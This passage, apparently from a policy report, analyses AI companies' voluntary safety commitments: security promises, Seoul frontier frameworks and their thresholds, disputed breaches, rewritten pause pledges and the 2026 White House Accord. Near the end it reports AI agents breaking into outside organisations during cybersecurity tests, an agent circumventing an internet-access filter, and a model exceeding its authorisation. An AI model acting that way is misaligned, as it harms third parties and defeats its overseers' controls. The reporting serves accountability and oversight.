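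xAI used a few words where OpenAI used a long list, yet xAI's promise is clearer about the attacker. If a criminal group stole Grok's weights, the company could hardly claim to have met its standard. OpenAI's list would be more useful to an auditor checking whether particular defences existed. Ideally a company would publish both the attacker and a general description of the controls.

Meta promised to protect models in its strictest category, those with critical risks, against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Every company has a limited budget, and Meta was at least open about that. But the condition makes the promise very hard to break, because a company that declined to pay for a defence could call it impracticable.

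### Anthropic narrows its standard

Anthropic revised its security promise in May 2025, shortly before having to meet it. The March version of its policy required the ASL-3 standard to hold against criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, among others, but not against states that singled Anthropic out. The 14 May version also excluded sophisticated insiders (roughly, people who had or could request access to systems that process the weights). Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

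Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, pointed out the change and said the exclusion could apply to many employees. The exclusion matters a good deal on the RAND scale, because level 3 requires a company to stop insiders, such as its own engineers, as well as criminal gangs.

In Anthropic's favour, an engineer who works on the weights every day is one of the hardest people to defend against, and admitting that the defences would not stop such a person is better than claiming that they would. Anthropic also recorded the amendment in its published list of changes. The timing is harder to justify, because if a company can lower a standard a week before it has to meet it, the standard describes the company's existing defences and does little to improve them.

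Outsiders could make this criticism only because Anthropic had listed the attackers. Had it promised "strict" security in March, it could have stopped defending against the same insiders in May without changing the wording, and nobody outside would have known. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, since a company that makes a precise promise is criticized when it retreats. A joint pledge could reduce the problem by requiring every signatory to name the attackers it promises to defend against.

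### Can a company be precise without helping attackers?

The case for secrecy applies mainly to the controls, because a network diagram or a list of monitoring tools would save an attacker weeks of work. The auditor's name, the date of the last test and the assets it covered would be of little use to a thief. Whether a company should name the kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop is harder to judge, because promising to stop only criminals admits that a state might get in. But a capable intelligence service would probably find that out anyway, and Anthropic and xAI evidently thought the risk acceptable.

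Another objection is that a fixed list of controls goes out of date. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* argues that AI has increased the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks so much that companies must reconsider what "reasonable security" means. A 2023 pledge that prescribed particular software would look dated by now. In *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, the cybersecurity expert Michael Adjei likewise writes that one-size-fits-all rules never work when securing technology, though he favours external regulation.

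A promise to stop a named attacker stays useful for longer, because the company has to improve its controls as the attacker improves. Suppose AI tools let an amateur do for $1,000 what used to take a professional $10,000. A company with unchanged defences might then fall from level 2 to level 1. Its controls would still match the list in its pledge, but it would fail a new test against the attacker it had named. The objection is therefore strong against promises that only list controls, and it is also a reason to repeat the test.

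Recognised standards could fill some of the gaps. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compares the White House commitments with established cybersecurity frameworks to find which kinds of protection the companies left out, and suggests future commitments to cover them. A full analysis would also check whether each area had several independent defences, so that one failure would not expose everything. The paper does not apply that test because the commitments were so brief and the field so young. Negotiators could make this kind of comparison before the companies sign. They would still have to decide which attacker the companies must defend against, since a framework general enough for both a hospital and a weapons laboratory does not specify one.

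The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to develop a standard set of questions for reporting on its AI code of conduct. The OECD publishes the answers online. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the American policy group CAIDP, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School among the first organisations to report, in April 2025. Common questions make the answers easier to compare, but the organisations write the answers themselves, and a school and a frontier developer face very different security threats.

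Confidential audits are the most promising way to combine precision with secrecy. The auditor can see the network diagram, try to break in and tell the public only whether the company passed. This works only if the public knows what "passed" means and has some reason to trust the auditor. The White House Accord of 2026 calls for outside auditors but, as PYMNTS points out, does not require companies to publish the results. Adjei adds that companies appoint their own auditors and that their own boards review the findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes similar problems among outside groups that test models, which work without uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

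A company could meet most of these concerns by publishing a one-page statement after each audit. The statement would list the assets covered, the kind of attacker assumed, the date, the auditor, who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the company passed. Details of the controls would stay in the confidential report, so the statement would not show attackers how to get in. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each published one, their customers would see that the three companies had meant different things by "strict".

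## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the different limits companies set

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on the risks of their most capable models, and to stop if they could not stay within them. Each company would choose and publish its own limits. This arrangement, shown in the last row of the six-company table above, works only if the published limits are definite.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

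The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit. Nine of the first signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

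The companies repeated most of the White House promises of 2023 and added a new duty, to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first four, the companies promise to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
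- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all.

The governments and companies did not define "severe risk", so each company decides which harms count and how much of a harm is intolerable. Companies promised to explain how they set these thresholds and to take advice on them from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate". Each company also judges whether it has stayed within its limits, and may continue developing and deploying a model if it assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

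Companies can base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. One company can therefore set a threshold for what its model can do, while another sets one for how often its model refuses to do it. The main constraint, stated at the end of the text, is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," a demanding standard that a company with a vague threshold does not meet.

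Another gap is that the definition of frontier AI covers only models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose best model is less capable than those could argue that it has no frontier model and nothing to halt. Companies must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, but a company could meet this requirement by saying that none do.

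Supporters expected the commitments to lead to something firmer. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that they would speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the form of the promise but warned that a company could publish a meaningless framework without people noticing. It added that where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards are sufficient are crucial, but that it is hard to write a commitment about either.

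### Twelve of twenty companies published a framework

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had not. METR also did not count IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

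Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have prompted them. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, published around the time of the Paris summit, before California passed its law requiring such documents. This timing is fairly good evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks they would not otherwise have published, since the Seoul deadline is the most obvious reason for so many to publish at once.

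The frameworks' contents are less reassuring. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contains and quotes the relevant passages. Some of these elements closely match what the companies promised in Seoul.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
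| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. A company without capability thresholds has not necessarily broken its commitment, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold. A framework with no conditions for halting development is harder to excuse, because every signatory promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control.

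METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a weak threshold counts the same as a strong one. METR is also an expert but not a detached reviewer, because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and advises companies on writing them.

The frameworks also differ widely on what counts as a severe risk. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These may be the most likely harms for a company that sells to businesses, but most of the other signatories meant something different by severe risk.

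OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

### One risk in five frameworks

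Help with biological weapons is the best risk to compare across the leading developers, because all of them cover it. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which METR still listed as the latest in November, and both of OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI still used the older one in September 2026 to classify its new model Astra, but by November it was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 frameworks that METR compared.

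| Company | What triggers action | How the company measures it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, help with novel weapons | An argument from all the evidence, published in a Risk Report | Safeguards at least as strong as its current ones |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices with known threats; separately, help with novel ones | Proxy tests, then expert review | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
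| Google DeepMind | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | Reference scenarios, compared with a world without generative AI | Stronger security and limits on deployment |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario | The help it gives towards each scenario | A halt to development if Meta can't reduce the risk |
| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | Benchmarks and refusal tests | More safeguards before deployment |

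Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first threshold at models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for such models, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The second threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

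In response to the second threshold, Anthropic will extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, which would probably mean security at about RAND level 4, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and only for models that can automate AI research. Neither biological threshold triggers a halt by itself, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

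OpenAI describes its measurements in more detail. It first runs tests that act as proxies for dangerous ability, having decided in advance which scores are significant. A low score can help rule out a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it, so experts then examine the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people could get the model to do, and it has sometimes been cautious and treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It is less clear what happens after that. A critical review of the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the safeguards against misuse sensible but could not tell "what level of assurance would suffice".

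xAI's limit is the easiest to check. An outsider with a list of restricted questions could put them to the model and count the answers. But 1 in 20 is a generous allowance for a subject this dangerous. Suppose a model answers 4 percent of such requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 times has a 56 percent chance of at least one answer, since 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker may do better by learning from each refusal.

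All five companies make the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead rests heavily on rivals posing similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Outside experts advise several of the five, but none of the companies gives them a veto.

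### The same model can pass in one company and fail in another

The companies could reach different conclusions about a model that gives a biology student substantial help in making a known pathogen when a rival's free model already gives the same help. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so this model would cross its threshold. It would probably cross Google DeepMind's too if the added harm were large enough, because Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic would probably also conclude that the model significantly helps the student. Meta could reasonably answer that the model does not "uniquely" enable anything. At xAI, the outcome would depend on how often the model refused.

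A model might be no use to students but make it easier for trained virologists to turn a moderately dangerous known agent into a highly dangerous one. Meta describes almost exactly this scenario in its framework. Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with basic training and its second concerns novel weapons, so the model might cross neither. OpenAI places a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier.

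Meta is more lenient in the first case and probably stricter in the second. The earlier example of six companies put everyone's standards on one ten-point scale, but these limits do not fit on one. An outsider can therefore hold each company to its own words but cannot easily tell which promised the most. All five could reach their different conclusions without breaking the Seoul commitments, which is good evidence for the charge that companies interpret the commitments differently.

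These differences matter less in practice than the examples suggest. A company whose model crosses a threshold usually has to add safeguards. The main safeguard against this kind of misuse is to make the model refuse, and a company may do that even if its model is below the threshold. The choice of threshold matters most when the safeguards fail, or when a company wants to release the model's weights, because it can't control how people use the model after that.

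### Low marks from different graders

METR did not grade the frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria came from established risk management in safety-critical industries and covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

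The researchers work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies and argues for stricter risk management. They chose a demanding standard. Engineers in older industries can estimate how often a valve fails because they have records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted weapons. A low score for numerical risk tolerance may therefore partly reflect immature science. Immature science does not excuse the lack of a capability threshold for a pause, because a company can set one without any failure data.

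According to the study, a company would score 52 percent if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The highest-scoring company could therefore raise its score by about half just by copying its competitors. It would still fall well short of what the graders wanted, because none of the frameworks includes the rest.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies from A to F in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades around D. Safety frameworks are only one of the six areas, which also include current harms and information sharing, so the overall grade is a weak measure of how well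 a company wrote its framework.

In both exercises, the graders rated the leading companies far below what they consider good practice. Like the scores for the White House commitments, these ratings don't measure how dangerous a company's models are.

### Empty promise or useful experiment?

Critics can read these different limits as proof that the Seoul commitments had no common content. Defenders of the commitments can call this an experiment in which companies try different limits until a standard emerges. If the defenders are right, companies should be learning from experience and their frameworks should be growing more alike.

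Anthropic has published a good deal about what it learned. In 2023 it promised full evaluations every three months, but it later found that this schedule led its staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and its thresholds because the science was not precise enough to set one. It has struggled to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and revised that definition twice between April and July 2026. Other companies can use these findings to avoid the same mistakes. However, each change also gave Anthropic more discretion, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company made a change because of what it learned or because it was convenient.

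The biological thresholds have become more alike. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and G42 all have a threshold for models that help a person with limited training make a weapon, and several add a higher level for novel weapons. Anthropic's second threshold used to cover models that help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. Since May 2026 it has resembled OpenAI's highest tier, which covers models that enable an expert to create a dangerous new threat. Both companies now concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, although Anthropic's earlier thresholds also covered nuclear and radiological ones.

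Some of this convergence came from the EU's Code of Practice rather than from experiment. OpenAI added harmful manipulation and loss of control to its legal framework because the code covers them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any developer may copy, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on what companies had written themselves. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The experiment therefore contributed to a standard, at least for what a framework should contain.

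Companies agree much less on how strong the safeguards must be. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's" and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. At the Seoul launch, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng called for thresholds to be "interoperable". Governments could test for this by describing several hypothetical models and asking every signatory how its framework would classify each one. The answers would show whether similar wording leads to similar decisions, without revealing any secrets.

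OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened the arrangement by making some of their commitments depend on competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported. Anthropic now ties its promises of delay to what competitors do. Their reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But letting each company set its own limit keeps the least careful developer from lowering everyone's standards only while the limits are independent. If a stricter company may loosen its standard when a laxer one moves ahead, the least careful developer again influences what the others have promised.

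## Disputed breaches, rewritten promises and releases held back

In 2025, Google and a group of British parliamentarians disagreed about whether the company had broken the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text does not settle when a company has "deployed" a model or how soon it must report on one, and the two sides disagreed on both points. Neither disputed the main dates.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before its safety report

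Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limitations. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have violated the White House commitments, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments.

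Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google would release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and then publish the card at the production launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, with only a brief section on safety. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google either hadn't finished its tests or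 had decided to withhold the results until every user had the model. Outsiders could not tell from the delay which was true.

On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and had not answered Fortune's questions about whether they included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

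In July, a parliamentary question asked the British government to assess whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the Institute was in discussions with developers. She also welcomed a recent Google framework, but did not say whether the company had kept its promise (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

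The campaign group PauseAI UK then organised an open letter, published on 29 August and signed by about 60 parliamentarians. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

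Google DeepMind responded that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that these third parties included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave UK AISI the model only after releasing it to the public.

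### Did Google break its promise?

The answer depends on how one reads four phrases in the Seoul text.

| Words in the text | The critics' reading | A reading that favours Google |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks "before deploying" | A model is deployed once anyone can use it | An experimental release comes before deployment, and Google had run its own tests anyway |
| "Publicly report" capabilities and limitations | By the day of release | At any time, since there is no deadline |
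| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Let outsiders test the model before release | The company decides when outside tests are appropriate |
| "Explain how, if at all" outsiders take part | Answer for each model, at least when asked | Describe the company's general practice |

Google's argument about the word "experimental" is weak, because a release to hundreds of millions of people is hardly a limited trial, and the risks of misuse depend on who can use a model rather than on its label. Google has a better defence of the report's timing, because the White House commitment to publish reports on significant new models has no deadline either. The companies never promised to publish safety reports in time to help people decide whether to rely on a model, though most readers would assume that the reports should arrive by then.

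Google's silence about the Institute is harder to defend. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes the same distinction, accusing Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating the commitments by refusing to say whether governments had tested the model. Google could reply that it had promised a general explanation and not an answer about each model. That reading is strained, because Google made the promise under the heading of transparency and gave the answer five months later without apparent difficulty.

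Google was not the worst performer. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by late August. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since some other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. Google could not have used that defence after advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

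A publication deadline in the Seoul text, such as "on or before the day when members of the public can first use the model", would have prevented most of the argument. A deadline that strict could lead staff to rush their tests, so a promise to publish within a month of release might produce better reports. Either deadline would have let the British government answer the question it avoided in July.

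Google handled its next major model differently. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the release of Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" on 18 November 2025. It named the same three testing companies and said the UK Institute had received early access. The safety report was available on launch day, when The Stack linked to it. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) ties the company's main tests for dangerous capabilities to the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, so calling a release a preview no longer postpones them.

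This came close to what the parliamentarians had asked for, at least for one model. The letter may have helped, but EU obligations for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, so Google also had a legal reason to improve its reporting.

### Signatories that missed the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 is easier to judge because it has a deadline. In March, METR listed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Three of these had joined after the Seoul summit and so had less time. xAI had published only a draft. Of the seven, only NVIDIA had published a framework by December.

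The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, made the broader accusation that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, had not fulfilled every component of the promise. Meta could dispute this by arguing about what each component requires. Mistral AI could not make that argument about the deadline, because it had published nothing. Its best excuse would be that none of its models met the Seoul text's definition of a frontier model.

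A clear breach had no more visible consequences than a disputed one. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when the British government had to say what it was doing to make all the signatories honour their commitments, it gave almost the same answer as it had about Google. Precise wording makes it possible to establish a breach, but enforcement still depends on someone being willing to act.

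### OpenAI makes room for careless rivals

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, allowed the company to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI added the exception for when rivals lack comparable safeguards, writing that then "we may adjust our requirements".

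OpenAI said this was a response to changes in what other developers had released, and set four conditions. Before making any adjustment, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

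The last condition may require little. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met. It could argue that anyone who wants to misuse a model will use the rival's. A third company could then make the same argument about both of them.

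Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Some coverage made the clause sound worse than it was. Kahn and Nolan wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor already had a similar one, but the clause mentions neither critical risk nor any particular release. They also found that experts disagreed about the new framework, and that some praised OpenAI for being open about how it would decide. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the most useful part of the clause, because outsiders could catch OpenAI if it quietly lowered its safeguards.

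### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2024, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

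Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It replaced the old promise with more disclosure, including regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work.

This change has some merit. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise misleads people by leaving it in place, and Anthropic at least announced that it was withdrawing this one. But a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because a company with a comfortable lead loses little by stopping for a few months and may do so without a promise.

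Anthropic could instead have addressed its concern about rivals by promising to pause whenever certain named competitors agreed to do the same and let outsiders confirm it. Anthropic would not have to stop alone, and the other companies would have a reason to accept. If they refused, the promise would achieve little, but their refusal would be public.

Neither rewrite clearly breaks the Seoul commitments. The companies promised in Seoul to halt in the extreme case, with no exception for competition. However, the text archived by AGORA also allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to "evolve" if they publish their reasons. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise if it explains why. Critics could reply that a company may change how it keeps risks below a threshold but not whether it does so, and the text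 supports both readings.

These changes, like Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025, were at least visible. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that many companies' commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Transformer called its article on Anthropic's new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work, although no law required it.

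OpenAI's pauses followed a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

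On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so its models reached real targets. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

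OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

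OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run, so the August pauses did not delay that model for long. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because Anthropic had launched a new model only days before. It is also better evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product when competition is close.

### Why did the companies stop?

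The joint pledges are probably the weakest explanation for the pauses. If the Seoul commitments had caused them, companies would likely have stopped when a model reached a threshold, and other signatories with similar models would likely have stopped at about the same time. Instead, most of these pauses followed an incident and took place at the company whose agents had caused it. The Seoul and White House promises to report publicly on new models would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack took place during an evaluation inside OpenAI.

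OpenAI's policy best explains its decision of 7 August. The company had defined the Critical level in advance, and its framework calls for safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. When OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, it limited Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Supporters of safety frameworks hope the frameworks will work this way. The case offers little support for the Seoul commitments, however, because OpenAI's framework predates them.

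Anthropic's policy does much less to explain its pause. By then, the company promised delays only in narrow circumstances, which did not include misconfigured tests, so it did more than it had promised. This counts against the idea that a company will never pause once it has dropped a pledge to do so. It also suggests that Anthropic's willingness to pause did not come from the pledge.

Fear of liability fits both companies' August pauses well. A company whose software breaks into someone else's systems may face lawsuits and investigations, and its legal position would be much worse if it knew about the problem and continued the same training. US Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry into OpenAI only in September, so it cannot explain OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission began investigating several AI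 companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it is unclear whether the two companies knew about the investigation when they paused. They also had a practical reason to stop, because they needed to fix their controls before running similar agents again.

Public pressure may have mattered more in OpenAI's September pause. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, instead said the trigger was the agent that evaded the filter on 20 September. If that account is right, OpenAI was mainly responding to another failure of its controls, although the publicity would still have made it harder to do nothing.

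The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to attribute to one cause. OpenAI's policy required it to test the model, and the tests found that the model exceeded its instructions. But customers would not want such an agent and might sue if it damaged their systems, so OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to hold it back even without a policy.

Companies could make their decisions to pause easier to interpret by stating which rule required the pause and what must happen before it ends. OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence, so an outsider who thought it had restarted too early would have no agreed test to cite.

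## The 2026 White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, within days of OpenAI's latest pause, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. President Trump also signed and called the agreement "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that the accord specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it.

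Several other executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all signed the 2023 commitments, so a general dislike of pledges probably doesn't explain their absence from this one. It is unclear whether they declined to sign or were not asked.

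### Four layers on one page

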